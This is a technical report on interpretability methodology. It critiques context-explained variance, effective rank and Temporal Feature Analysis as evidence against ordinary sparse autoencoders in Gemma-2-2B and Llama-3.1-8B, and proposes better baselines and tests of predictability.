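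These results favour a real effect of context over an effect of how documents begin, which makes it more plausible that context drives the growth in effective rank. But the increase in entropy does not show that the activations spread into more directions, because this entropy also increases when a cloud of activations expands without changing shape. In Llama, the fitted line associates a drop of 1 in prediction error with about 263 additional units of entropy. Since the activations have 4,096 coordinates, stretching the whole cloud by 6.6 percent would add that much without changing the effective rank. The results also come from the final layer, where a model prepares its prediction of the next token, while Lubana and colleagues trained their SAEs near the middle of each model.

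## Context-explained variance: definition, calculation and baselines

Context-explained variance relates each activation to the earlier activations of its own text, whereas effective rank does not. Lubana and colleagues report values of up to 80 percent with 500 tokens of context. To interpret this figure, we need to know how much variance 500 activations from unrelated texts would explain.

### The calculation

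The measure needs B texts, a target position t and a window size w. The appendix of the ICLR version describes the following procedure:

1. Average the target activations x_t over the texts, and subtract this mean from every target and every context activation.
2. For each text, stack the w activations before the target into a matrix X with w rows and D columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition X = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V with nonzero singular values are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the context.
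4. Keep only those columns and compute the projection c_t = V Vᵀ x_t, which is the part of x_t that lies in that space.
5. Compute the variance of each coordinate across texts, for the projections and for the targets, and divide one sum by the other:

explained share = Σ_d var(c_{t,d}) / Σ_d var(x_{t,d}).

The toy array from the start of the report can illustrate this with t = 3 and w = 1. The mean at position 3 is (5/3, 1/3, −1/3). Subtracting it gives these vectors, rounded to two decimals:

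| | Context (position 2) | Target (position 3) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (−0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67, 2.33) | (−0.67, 0.67, 0.33) |
| Text B | (−0.67, −1.33, 0.33) | (−0.67, 1.67, −1.67) | (0.67, 1.33, −0.33) |
| Text C | (−1.67, 1.67, 0.33) | (0.33, −2.33, −0.67) | (1.37, −1.37, −0.27) |

The total variance is 2.13 for the projections and 6 for the targets, so one token of context explains about 36 percent of the variance. That is hardly more than chance, because a random direction in three-dimensional space captures a third of a vector's squared length on average.

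The result is slightly lower than the projections' share of the squared length, which is 40 percent. The targets average zero after centring, but the projections may not, and calculating their variance subtracts their average. The two shares are close when the projections average near zero across many texts.

Texts with longer centred target activations have more influence on the result. A centred target twice as long as another contributes four times as much to the denominator. Lubana and colleagues scale each activation to length 1 for effective rank, but their description of this analysis mentions centring and not scaling. The lengths of the centred context activations don't matter, since the span depends only on their directions.

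For the same reason, a direction counts in full even if the context barely extends along it. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are almost identical, but they span the whole plane and reproduce (0, 1) exactly, with weights of −1,000 and 1,000. In practice, the calculation needs a cutoff below which singular values are treated as zero, and raising it lowers the explained share.

The choice of which mean to subtract matters even more. In one version of the preprint, Lubana and colleagues say they project onto a "PCA basis" of the context window. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts by subtracting the mean of its input, which here would be the mean of the window. That would remove whatever all the activations in the window share, which is much of what the measure is supposed to detect. The procedure in the appendix avoids this problem by subtracting a mean over texts instead.

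### The reported result

Lubana and colleagues plot the share of variance explained by context against position for windows of 1, 9, 40 and 161 tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They also plot two baselines, "random directions" and "first token". The "random directions" baseline presumably replaces the context with randomly chosen directions.

Their description of the analysis does not define the first-token baseline. If the baseline projects each target onto the activation of the text's first token, it uses very little context, since that activation depends on no other token. When every text begins with the same start marker, as is usual for both models, the activation is also the same in every text, so the baseline would measure how much of the variance lies along one fixed direction.

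Lubana and colleagues do not list the values of their curves, but they print two fitted formulas, one for each model:

1.31 − 1.58 x^(−0.17) and 1.35 − 1.52 x^(−0.14).

Here x appears to be the number of context tokens when the window covers all the preceding text. At x = 500, the formulas give 76 and 71 percent, which fits the statement that 500 tokens explain up to 80 percent. One version of the preprint instead gives 80 percent for windows of up to 100 tokens, but at x = 100 the formulas give only 59 and 55 percent.

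The growth is gradual under both formulas. The first gives 22 percent at x = 9, 47 percent at x = 40 and 64 percent at x = 161. The second gives 23, 44 and 60 percent at the same values of x. Neither works for the shortest contexts, since both are negative at x = 1.

### A fixed part and a fresh part

A simple model shows how context can explain an activation. Let every activation in a text be the sum of a part s that stays fixed throughout the text and a part e_t that is new at each token:

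x_t = s + e_t.

The fixed part, s, might represent the topic or language of the text. It differs between texts and accounts for a fraction a of the variance. The fresh part, e_t, accounts for the remaining 1 − a. All these parts are perpendicular to one another. If we scale the activations to length 1, s has squared length a and each e_t has squared length 1 − a.

The dot product of two different activations from the same text is a. By symmetry, the projection of x_t gives every context activation the same weight, so we only need to project onto their sum, which is

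u = w s + (the sum of w fresh parts).

Its squared length is a w² + (1 − a) w, and its dot product with x_t is a w. The squared length of a projection onto u is the square of the dot product divided by the squared length of u, so

explained share = a² w / (a w + 1 − a).

| Tokens of context (w) | Explained share, a = 0.5 | Explained share, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
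| 100 | 0.495 | 0.80 |

One token of context explains a² of the variance, because the fixed part is mixed with that token's fresh part. Adding more tokens averages out their fresh parts, so the explained share approaches a. When a = 0.5, the explained share reaches 95 percent of this limit with 19 tokens.

The procedure subtracts the target position's mean from both the target and the context activations, but earlier positions may have different means. Any difference remains in the context activations as a component that the target does not have. In the model with a = 0.5, a component with a squared length of 0.1 that is the same at every context position lowers the limit from 0.5 to about 0.42. Subtracting each position's own mean would avoid this.

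There is independent evidence that activations have a fixed part. In the model, the average dot product of two activations from one text is *a*, however far apart they are. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this average in five language models, including Gemma-2-2B, after subtracting the mean activation and scaling the average squared length to 1. The average fell as the two tokens got farther apart, then approached a plateau, which was higher in deeper layers. They attribute the plateau to each text's own mean activation. When they shuffled the positions within each text, only this text-wide component remained.

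A low effective rank can't produce such a plateau by itself, because after centring, positive and negative dot products between activations from unrelated texts cancel to an average of zero. Context-explained variance is based on squared lengths, which can't cancel, so even unrelated activations always explain some of the variance.

The decline before the plateau is evidence that some content lasts for only part of a text, which the simple model leaves out. Cagnetta and Acevedo connect the decline to SAE features (directions in an SAE's dictionary) that stay active over many consecutive tokens. In Gemma-2-2B on the Pile, they took stretches of text in which such a feature was active and removed its direction from all the activations except the last. This lowered their average dot product with the last activation by 3.9 percent. Removing three persistent features lowered it by 7.5 percent,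 and removing every active feature by 59 percent. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist had no measurable effect. The content shared by a text's activations is therefore spread over many features.

The fitted formulas also grow more slowly with window length than the simple model predicts. With a = 0.29, nine tokens of context explain about 23 percent, close to the fitted value, but no window could explain more than 29 percent. With a = 0.8, 500 tokens explain 80 percent, but a single token already explains 64 percent. Either the activations share many kinds of content that persist over different lengths of text, or larger windows explain more by chance.

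### Order and sign

Reversing or shuffling the activations in the context window after the model has computed them does not change any projection, because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Their signs do not matter either. In text B of the toy array, the target has a negative dot product with its context, and the projection is the context activation multiplied by −1. This projection counts as explained variance, just as it would if the target and context pointed in similar directions.

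The surrogate that Lubana and colleagues use for effective rank would therefore be a poor baseline for context-explained variance. It shuffles positions within each text, so each target would still be projected onto activations from its own text. In the model with a fixed and a fresh part, the explained share would not change.

Distance can still matter because it determines which activations are in the window. Researchers could compare the 40 tokens immediately before a target with 40 tokens that end 400 tokens earlier. A fixed part would contribute equally to both results, while content that fades would contribute more to the first. The published curves do not separate these effects because every window ends just before the target, so a larger window also reaches further back.

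### Random directions

In a space with D dimensions, w perpendicular directions chosen at random explain w/D of a vector's squared length on average. This is because a full set of D perpendicular directions accounts for all of the squared length, and when the set is randomly oriented, each direction accounts for the same share on average, 1/D. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to activations with 512 coordinates, where 32 directions can represent 32/512, or 6.25 percent, of the variance of random vectors.

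With 500 tokens of context, this chance level is about 22 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 12 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference comes only from the length of the activations (2,304 and 4,096 numbers), so the same share of explained variance is further above chance in Llama.

Once w reaches D, the context explains all of the variance in an activation, because any D activations span the whole space unless one of them is an exact weighted sum of the others. In Gemma, 2,304 tokens of context would explain 100 percent of any activation, even one from a text in another language.

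The fitted formulas describe the measured range but cannot hold for contexts this long. At w = D they give between 84 and 93 percent, depending on the formula and the model, when the true value would be 100. They then pass 100 percent at about 14,000 and 36,000 tokens and keep rising towards limits of 131 and 135 percent, which is impossible because a projection can never be longer than the original vector.

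### Unrelated activations in few directions

Random directions are too weak a baseline because, unlike real activations, they spread over the whole space. If the activations of unrelated texts were independent and spread evenly over the same 400 of 4,096 dimensions, a window of 161 of them would span 161 of those dimensions. It would therefore explain 161/400, or 40 percent, of a new activation's variance. The random-directions baseline would be only 161/4,096, or 4 percent, so the result would be ten times the baseline without any dependence on context. A window of 400 or more tokens would explain all of the variance.

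This example is plausible, since the main plot for Llama-3.1-8B shows effective rank on an axis from about 300 to 500. A low effective rank can therefore raise context-explained variance by itself.

With a window of one, the share of variance that an unrelated activation explains is the average squared cosine similarity between two unrelated activations. For centred activations of length 1, this is exactly 1 divided by the effective rank, so an effective rank of 100 gives a share of 1 percent.

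For larger windows, the result depends on the whole spectrum of eigenvalues. Let λ_i be the share of the variance along axis i. If the activations are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, random-matrix theory gives a good approximation. First find the number κ for which

Σ λ_i / (λ_i + κ) = w.

The explained share is then

Σ λ_i² / (λ_i + κ).

The window captures a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of axis i. This fraction is close to 1 for strong axes and close to 0 for weak ones, and the fractions add up to w because the window spans w dimensions. If d axes are equally strong, every fraction is w/d, as in the example with 400 dimensions.

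For example, an uneven spectrum could have 40 axes with 1.5 percent of the variance each and 1,000 axes with 0.04 percent each. Its effective rank would be 109, which is within the range of the main plot for Gemma.

| Tokens of context | Random directions in Gemma | Unrelated activations with this spectrum | Fitted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4% | 8% | 22–23% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 28% | 44–47% |
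| 161 | 7% | 56% | 60–64% |
| 500 | 22% | 77% | 71–76% |

Activations unrelated to the target would explain as much variance at 500 tokens as Lubana and colleagues report for real context, but far less than real context at 9 and 40 tokens. If Gemma's spectrum were like this one, the results for the short windows would be better evidence that activations depend on context than the 80 percent figure is.

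The spectrum is invented, and another spectrum with the same effective rank could give a different result. If 109 axes shared the variance equally, the effective rank would also be 109, but 109 unrelated activations would explain all of the variance. Gemma's actual chance level has to be computed from its activations.

A window of w tokens that is independent of the target cannot, on average, explain more variance than the w strongest axes together. In the invented spectrum, the nine strongest axes hold 13.5 percent of the variance, so explaining 22 percent with nine tokens would prove that targets depend on their own context. For 500 tokens, the limit is 78 percent, which the fitted formulas do not exceed. Researchers could compute this limit from the eigenvalues at the target position, given enough texts to estimate them.

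### Context from other texts

A more direct baseline keeps every target but replaces its context with activations from another text. For example, the target of text 1 could be projected onto the window of text 2, the target of text 2 onto the window of text 3, and so on. Everything else stays the same, including the positions and the subtracted mean. Subtracting this baseline from the variance explained by a text's own context gives the contribution of belonging to the same text.

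The baseline automatically includes the effects of everything that makes activations alike across texts, such as low effective rank and common words. Almost any 500 tokens of English contain commas and several instances of "the", and activations of the same word tend to cluster, so windows from thousands of unrelated documents could explain an activation for "the" well.

The whole baseline window should come from one other text. The activations in a real window overlap because they share a text's topic and style. If each baseline activation came from a different text, the activations would be more varied and would probably cover more of the strong axes, making the baseline too high.

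A second version could choose the replacement context from the same kind of source. Code resembles other code more than it resembles a novel, so part of any advantage of a text's own context may reflect only the type of document. The Pile records the source of each text, which makes this comparison easy.

These baselines could considerably change how the result is interpreted. Suppose a text's own context explains 64 percent of the variance at w = 161. If other texts explained 10 percent, most of that 64 percent would depend on the particular text. If they explained 56 percent, as in the invented spectrum, the text's own context would add only 8 percentage points.

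Neither the preprint nor the ICLR version reports such a baseline. Lubana and colleagues define surrogates for effective rank and autocorrelation, but they compare the projections only with random directions and the first token.

In the closest later test, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied SAE features at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same Gemma layer on which Lubana and colleagues trained their SAEs. They first reconstructed each activation with an ordinary SAE. They then added a contribution from the features active a fixed number of tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per feature, and measured how much of the remaining error this removed in new texts. As a control, they kept the same targets but took the earlier features from shuffled documents, made by joining sentences from different sources.

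Earlier features from the true document reduced the error, but by less as the distance grew. Features from the shuffled documents did not reduce it. This is good evidence that activations depend on the specific text they come from, and not only on what all texts have in common.

This test does not supply the missing baseline for the 80 percent figure. The SAE receives the target activation as input, so the test concerns only the SAE's reconstruction error. Luo and colleagues also use the same weights for every token and test them on new texts, so unrelated features are unlikely to help by chance. The projection, however, fits up to 500 new weights to each target. Unrelated activations could therefore explain a large share of the variance in the projection, even though unrelated features gave no gain in this test.

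## Being expressible from context and being predictable from it

We need the activation itself to find the weights for its projection. If 500 tokens of context explain 80 percent of the variance, then most of what varies in x_t can be written in terms of its context, but this doesn't show that anyone could have forecast x_t before the model read the token at position t. Lubana and colleagues treat expressing and predicting as the same thing when they write that much of the variance "can be predicted (expressed)" from past activations. They also write in their appendix that values near 1 "indicate high predictability from context".

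### Copying and shifting

Two artificial sequences show that neither property implies the other. In both, every activation has 2,304 coordinates, as in Gemma-2-2B, and is a vector of length 1 along one of the coordinate axes.

In the copying sequence, a text's first 100 activations lie along 100 different axes, picked at random, and the next activation is a copy of a randomly chosen one of them. The projection explains all of the copy's variance by giving the original a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. A forecaster cannot know which activation will be copied, so the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all 100, which explains about 1 percent of the variance.

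In the shifting sequence, the first activation lies along a random axis and each later one lies along the next axis, returning to axis 1 after axis 2,304. Anyone who knows this rule can predict every later activation exactly. But each activation is perpendicular to the 500 before it, so the projection explains almost none of its variance.

The two properties also coincide in some sequences. In the model with a fixed part and a fresh part, the best weights are the same for every text, so we can choose them in advance and the forecast explains as much as the projection. This requires the fresh parts to be exactly perpendicular. Random activations are not exactly perpendicular, so 500 unrelated ones can express about 22 percent of a new activation's variance in Gemma without forecasting any of it.

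### Stronger tests

A test of prediction has to settle its rule on some texts and then apply the rule unchanged to others. The simplest rule gives one weight to each distance:

forecast = β_1 x_{t−1} + β_2 x_{t−2} + … + β_w x_{t−w}.

With 500 tokens of context, this rule has 500 weights, which are the same for every target. The forecast lies in the span of the context, so it cannot be closer to x_t than the projection is. The forecast works only if content persists along the same directions.

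A more flexible rule replaces each weight with a D × D matrix. A matrix can turn one direction into another, so the forecast can leave the span of the context and do better than the projection. One matrix is enough to forecast the shifting sequence perfectly. For Gemma, each matrix has 5.3 million entries, enough to fit many accidental patterns in the training texts, so the rule needs to be tested on new texts.

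A nonlinear predictor, such as a small neural network, can also use interactions between earlier activations. Suppose two earlier activations each point up or down at random along some axis, and x_t points up if they agree and down if they don't. Neither activation alone helps predict x_t, so no linear forecast explains any of its variance, but a nonlinear one can be right every time.

The mutual information between x_t and its context is the amount by which knowing the context reduces our uncertainty about x_t. It doesn't require a single best guess. In the copying sequence, x_t could lie along any of 2,304 axes before we see the context (11.2 bits of uncertainty) and along any of 100 afterwards (6.6 bits). The context therefore supplies about 4.5 bits, although the best forecast explains only 1 percent of the variance. However, mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with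 thousands of coordinates.

| Test | Copying sequence | Shifting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the context | 100% | 0% |
| One fixed weight per distance | 1% | 0% |
| Fixed matrices | 1% | 100% |
| Nonlinear predictor | 1% | 100% |
| Mutual information | 4.5 of 11.2 bits | 11.2 of 11.2 bits |

Researchers have fitted fixed matrices to language-model activations, but mainly to study how well activations predict later tokens. *Future Lens* (2023) trained a linear model to map one activation to the final-layer activation at a later position, such as the one from which the language model predicts "York". The language model's own output step then converts the result into a token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a similar matrix on Gemma activations from part of the Pile, but scored it on how well it predicted the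 later token, not on how closely it matched an activation.

A predictor can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations without helping to predict the next token. Suppose one direction holds 99 percent of the variance and is easy to predict, while another holds 1 percent, cannot be predicted, and determines the next token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines when a small error in predicting activations fails to guarantee good token predictions. It notes that whitening, which rescales activations to have equal variance in every direction, leaves the token probabilities unchanged once the output step is refitted to match. In the example, whitening would cut the explained variance from 99 to 50 percent, although the activations would contain the same information. The share of variance explained therefore depends on how the model scales each direction.

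### The limit on any forecast

In a model that processes tokens from left to right, x_t depends only on the tokens up to position t. Given the earlier tokens, the only unknown is the token at position t. The best forecast of x_t is therefore the average of the activations that the possible tokens would produce, each weighted by its token's probability.

For example, suppose the token after "New" is "York" with probability 0.9 and "Delhi" with probability 0.1, and the two resulting activations are perpendicular and have length 1. The best forecast captures 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of the squared length on average. With 100 equally likely tokens and perpendicular activations of length 1, it would capture 1 percent. These figures would be higher if the possible activations shared some content.

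Researchers could approximate this limit without training a predictor by running the model on each of the few hundred most probable next tokens and averaging the resulting activations, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, no predictor that uses only earlier activations could do better on average, because earlier activations are computed from earlier tokens.

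The opposite experiment keeps the current token and changes the context. Chien, Zhang and Honey did this in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) with an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a state forward from word to word. They split 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* in two and ran the network on each second half, preceded either by its real first half or by one of 30 random segments from the novel. They then measured how quickly each unit's values became similar in the two conditions, where a unit is one coordinate of the state.

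About 70 percent of the 635 analysed units had a timescale of less than three words, and about 13 percent had a timescale of more than seven words. Higher layers retained the effect of context for longer. These figures may not hold for transformers, which can copy information directly from any earlier token, but the same experiment would work on them. It measures how much context matters once the current token is known. An activation could depend heavily on context in this sense and still be hard to forecast, because the forecast has to be made without knowing the current token.

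### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues built to separate predictable from novel content, replaces the projection with a trained rule. Let V be its dictionary of directions. The method processes an activation x_t in five steps:

1. It encodes x_t and every earlier activation by multiplying each by Vᵀ and setting negative results to zero. This gives one number per dictionary direction.
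2. An attention component compares the encoding of x_t, called the query, with the encodings of the earlier activations. It converts the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It uses these weights to blend learned transformations of the earlier encodings. The result is the predicted code z_p, and V z_p is the predicted part of the activation.
4. It subtracts V z_p from x_t and passes the remainder to an ordinary SAE encoder, which produces a sparse novel code z_n.
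5. It adds the two codes and reconstructs the activation as V(z_p + z_n).

Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x_t − V(z_p + z_n)‖² + λ R(z_n),

where R is the sparsity penalty and λ sets its strength. (The versions they trained use a limit on the number of active directions instead of a penalty.) The predicted code can use as many directions as it likes at no cost. In Bayesian terms, the method assumes independence between positions only for the novel codes. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this is still an assumption and that the novel codes might be correlated too.

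In the ICLR version, Lubana and colleagues describe the predicted part as a "convex combination of past data", a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1. A strict convex combination of earlier activations would lie in the span of the context. The learned transformations let the predicted part lie outside that span, so the method could handle the shifting sequence.

The method can also reproduce the copying sequence, which no forecaster can. The attention component uses x_t as the query, so it can find the earlier activation that matches x_t and give that activation nearly all the weight. The rule for choosing the weights is fixed, but x_t is one of its inputs, so the predicted part is not a forecast.

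According to Luo and colleagues, who trained their own version for comparison, the method also uses x_t after the prediction step, rescaling the predicted part to fit x_t as closely as possible before subtracting it. This makes the remainder exactly perpendicular to the predicted part. The rescaling alone would make the cosine similarity between the reconstructed parts small, though Lubana and colleagues take their value of −0.02 as a sign that the parts capture separate information. To turn the method into a real forecaster, one would use x_{t−1} as the query and leave out the rescaling.

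### How much the predicted part explains

Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. They also trained the predictor without a novel code. The table gives the share of variance each explains. The last row gives the predicted part's share of the reconstruction's norm, or length.

| | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
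| Best ordinary SAE | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| Predictor trained alone | 29% | 40% | 33% |
| Predicted part of the full method | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| Novel part of the full method | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Predicted part's share of the norm | 76% | 81% | 74% |

Even though the predictor trained alone takes x_t as an input, it explains only about half as much variance as the projection does with 500 tokens of context. Much of the variance the projection explains therefore seems to depend on fitting new weights to each target. The figures of 29 to 40 percent are not bounds on predictability, since removing x_t from the query would presumably lower them and a stronger predictor than a single attention layer might raise them.

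Lubana and colleagues remark that the predicted part's share of the norm, about 80 percent, is in line with their projection result. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because the projection analysis subtracts the mean activation first, whereas the norm includes it. If the mean held 80 percent of the squared length, a predictor that always returned the mean would account for that 80 percent but explain none of the variance. The comparable figures are the 11 to 17 percent of variance that the predicted part explains.

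The reconstruction errors suggest that the mean is indeed large. Suppose the mean holds a share m of the average squared length, and a method reproduces the mean correctly and explains a share r of the variance. Its squared error, divided by the average squared length, is then

error = (1 − m)(1 − r).

On web text, the predictor trained alone has a normalised error of 0.36 and explains 40 percent of the variance, so m is 0.4. The results for the ordinary SAEs and the full method, on all three kinds of text, also imply values of m between about a third and a half. For activations of length 1, m is the average cosine similarity between texts, so these values support the earlier suspicion that the lower of Gemma's two sets of effective ranks comes from uncentred activations.

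The novel part's errors are about 4, which is harder to explain because a method that always returned zero would have an error of 1. An error this large would require the novel part to be at least as long as a typical activation, which is hard to reconcile with it making up only a fifth to a quarter of the norm. A few extreme tokens or different ways of averaging could be responsible, but Lubana and colleagues do not discuss this. The norm shares therefore need more caution than the variance shares.

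### Competition between the two parts

The predictor explains 40 percent of the variance on web text when trained alone, but only 17 percent as part of the full method. This can happen because the training objective rewards the sum of the predicted and novel parts, so there is no benefit to predicting content that the novel code already reconstructs. The method therefore labels as predictable the content that was easier to put in the predicted code, which can be much less than the predictor could have predicted.

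Lubana and colleagues observed this competition during training. At first the novel part contributed most of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. After a chaotic period, the predicted part became dominant and the novel part's share gradually shrank. In some runs the novel part then suddenly became dominant again, and the predicted part became useless. This was rare in Gemma but frequent in Llama. For Llama, changing the sparsity rule to fix the average number of active directions over a batch, instead of the number for each token, solved the problem.

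They suggest a remedy based on the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity by making a forecast before each measurement and correcting it afterwards. One term of the objective would require the predicted part to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the other would require the novel part to reconstruct only the remainder. This would end the competition, but the predicted part would be a forecast only if x_t were also removed from the query.

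The split between the predicted and novel codes is nevertheless consistent. In Gemma, about 2,000 dictionary directions contribute to the predicted code and about 8,000 contribute mainly to the novel code. Lubana and colleagues report effective ranks of about 20 to 30 for predicted codes and 390 to 410 for novel codes. The predicted code therefore carries a small number of patterns, each spread over many dictionary directions, so a sparse code would need many active directions to represent each pattern.

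Luo and colleagues obtained weaker reconstructions when they trained Temporal Feature Analysis on half a billion tokens, with 16,384 dictionary directions and 20 active directions per token in the novel code. In Gemma, it explained 62 percent of the variance, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary SAE under the same conditions. Its attention component alone had about 1.07 billion parameters, while the entire SAE had 75.5 million. When they kept only the 20 largest contributions to each reconstruction, the explained variance fell to 29 percent for Temporal Feature Analysis and 72 percent for the SAE. The two groups used different settings, so whether the method matches SAEs may depend on how long it is trained and how many directions are active.

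### Dependence on the layer

At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about four fifths of the way through the model, the novel part eventually dominated the norm, not the predicted part. Lubana and colleagues believe this reflects a real difference between layers. They argue that late layers have to determine the next token, so the model probably discards contextual information that would interfere.

That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The novel part also took over in the failed Llama runs, so the result at layer 26 could be another training failure. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that the average similarity between distant activations of the same text reached a higher plateau in deeper layers. One would expect the opposite if late layers discarded shared content. Training the predictor alone at both layers and comparing the variance it explains would avoid the competition with the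 novel part.

### Features that persist

Luo and colleagues tested whether individual SAE features from earlier tokens help an SAE reconstruct a later activation. They fitted fixed weights on 200 documents and applied them to 100 others. At a distance of one token, the earlier features removed 0.6 to 0.9 percent of the SAE's error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4 percent in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, the gain fell to about 0.02 percent at 16 tokens.

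These gains are tiny. An SAE for Gemma leaves about 27 percent of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4 percent of its error raises the explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points. But the SAE has already reconstructed most of x_t from x_t itself, including most of what the context could have predicted, so the test doesn't measure how much earlier features would explain on their own.

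Another of their measurements gives a better idea of how long content lasts. They tracked how far activations extended along a feature's direction after the feature became active, compared with the average for all tokens. In real documents, this excess remained above zero after 512 tokens. Their fitted curves imply that with each tenfold increase in distance, the excess falls to roughly half in real documents and to about an eighth in documents made by joining unrelated sentences.

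Luo and colleagues also tested whether past features help along directions other than their own, as they would in the shifting sequence. They let each feature add contributions along the directions of eight others. Features with similar directions helped more than features that tended to be active nearby in the text, which helped only slightly more than matched random features. The useful past information in this test therefore lay mainly along each feature's own direction, though a predictor with many more connections might find other patterns.

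They then built persistence into the SAE. In a Persistent SAE, each feature j has a state h_j, which the method updates at every token:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t).

Here a_j(t) is the feature's new activity, computed from x_t, and λ_j is a number between 0 and 1 learned separately for each feature. The state is a running average, and the reconstruction uses the states of all features. With λ_j = 0.1, a tenth of the old state remains after each token, so the feature has almost no memory. One Gemma feature for cosmology terms has λ_j = 0.918, so its state takes about eight tokens to halve if there is no new activity.

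Most features had short learned memories, and a small minority had long ones. The median λ_j rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, so larger models may keep more content active across tokens. In Gemma, the Persistent SAE explained 73 percent of the variance, the same as an ordinary SAE. This figure measures reconstruction rather than prediction from context, because the new activity at each token comes from x_t.

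One of their control experiments is closer to a forecast. They took an ordinary SAE for Gemma, replaced its feature activities with running averages with the same λ for every feature, and refitted the directions used for reconstruction. A larger λ gives less weight to the current token and more to earlier ones.

| λ | Weight on the current token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 100% | 73% |
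| 0.5 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 12% |

With λ = 0.99, most of the 12 percent must come from earlier tokens. A better predictor would probably explain more, because this one uses the same memory of roughly 100 tokens for every feature and makes little use of the most recent words. Still, among the results for the Gemma layer that Lubana and colleagues studied, this is the closest to a forecast with fixed weights, and its 12 percent is far below the 80 percent that the projection can express.

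## What the measures imply for sparse autoencoders

Lubana and colleagues use the two measures in an argument against ordinary SAEs. The argument could fail even if both measurements were accurate, because it also depends on claims about what SAE training assumes and how that assumption affects the features an SAE learns.

### The argument from the prior

Let z_t be the code that an SAE gives to the activation x_t, meaning its list of dictionary weights, most of which are zero. As before, V is the dictionary, R the sparsity penalty and λ its strength. Training minimises the sum over all tokens of

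‖x_t − V z_t‖² + λ R(z_t).

Making this sum as small as possible is the same as making this product as large as possible:

∏ exp(−‖x_t − V z_t‖²) · ∏ exp(−λ R(z_t)).

In Bayesian terms, the factors containing x_t are the likelihood, which measures how well the codes fit the activations, and the factors containing R are the prior. This interpretation goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in the 1990s. The prior applies the same factor to each token's code, so it treats the codes as independent draws from a single distribution.

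From here, Lubana and colleagues argue as follows:

1. SAE training assumes that codes at different positions are independent and equally sparse.
2. Activations depend strongly on their context, which can express up to 80 percent of their variance.
3. The effective rank of activations grows along the text, so later activations need more features.
4. SAEs are therefore mismatched to the data and can miss its temporal structure.

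The 80 percent figure lacks a proper baseline, but other evidence, including Luo and colleagues' comparison with shuffled documents, supports the dependence on context. The arguments about how the prior affects the codes, and for inferring the number of features from effective rank, are weaker.

### Independent priors, dependent codes

Fitted codes can be correlated across tokens even when the prior treats them as independent. Suppose an SAE has a single feature, and let x be how far an activation extends along that feature's direction. If the penalty is proportional to the feature's weight z, training minimises (x − z)² + λz, and the best weight is x − λ/2 whenever x exceeds λ/2. With λ = 0.2, values of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 at three successive tokens get weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Because the penalty subtracts the same constant from each value, the weights are as correlated across tokens as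 the activations are.

In a full SAE, each code is a fixed function of its activation, so any dependence between activations can carry over to the codes. Results in the ICLR version suggest that some of it does. Lubana and colleagues find that, in short stories, the BatchTopK codes of two tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.12 when the tokens come from the same event and 0.01 when they come from different events.

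The prior also does not describe typical codes. An SAE that penalises the sum of its weights implies a continuous prior. If codes were drawn at random from this prior, no weight would be exactly zero, so every feature would be active on every token. Fitted codes are still sparse because the best-fitting code under such a penalty often has weights of exactly zero.

Lubana and colleagues can reply that the prior matters when there are many ways to reconstruct an activation about equally well, as there usually are with a dictionary of 16,384 directions for 2,304 coordinates. Suppose a feature for "stories about wizards" and a feature for the word "scarf" would reduce the error at the token "scarf" by the same amount, and the wizard feature was also active on the previous ten tokens. Ordinary SAE training would not favour the wizard feature for that reason, but a prior that favoured continuity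 would. On this view, SAE training allows codes to reflect context but does not encourage it. This claim is weaker than the one in the argument and easier to defend.

### Sparsity budgets and later activations

Effective rank does not determine the number of features in each activation, because a population of activations can have an effective rank of 100 even if each one contains a single concept. Lubana and colleagues could answer that the architecture makes activations likely to accumulate concepts, since attention keeps adding content from a growing context. That argument is reasonable, but the U-statistic does not test whether concepts accumulate.

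Even if later activations need more features, most kinds of SAE can supply them. The four kinds that Lubana and colleagues analyse limit the number of active features in different ways:

| Kind of SAE | Limit during training | Can the number differ between tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A penalty on the sum of the weights | Yes |
| JumpReLU | A penalty on the number of active features | Yes |
| TopK | Exactly K active features per token | No |
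| BatchTopK | An average of K active features over a batch | Yes |

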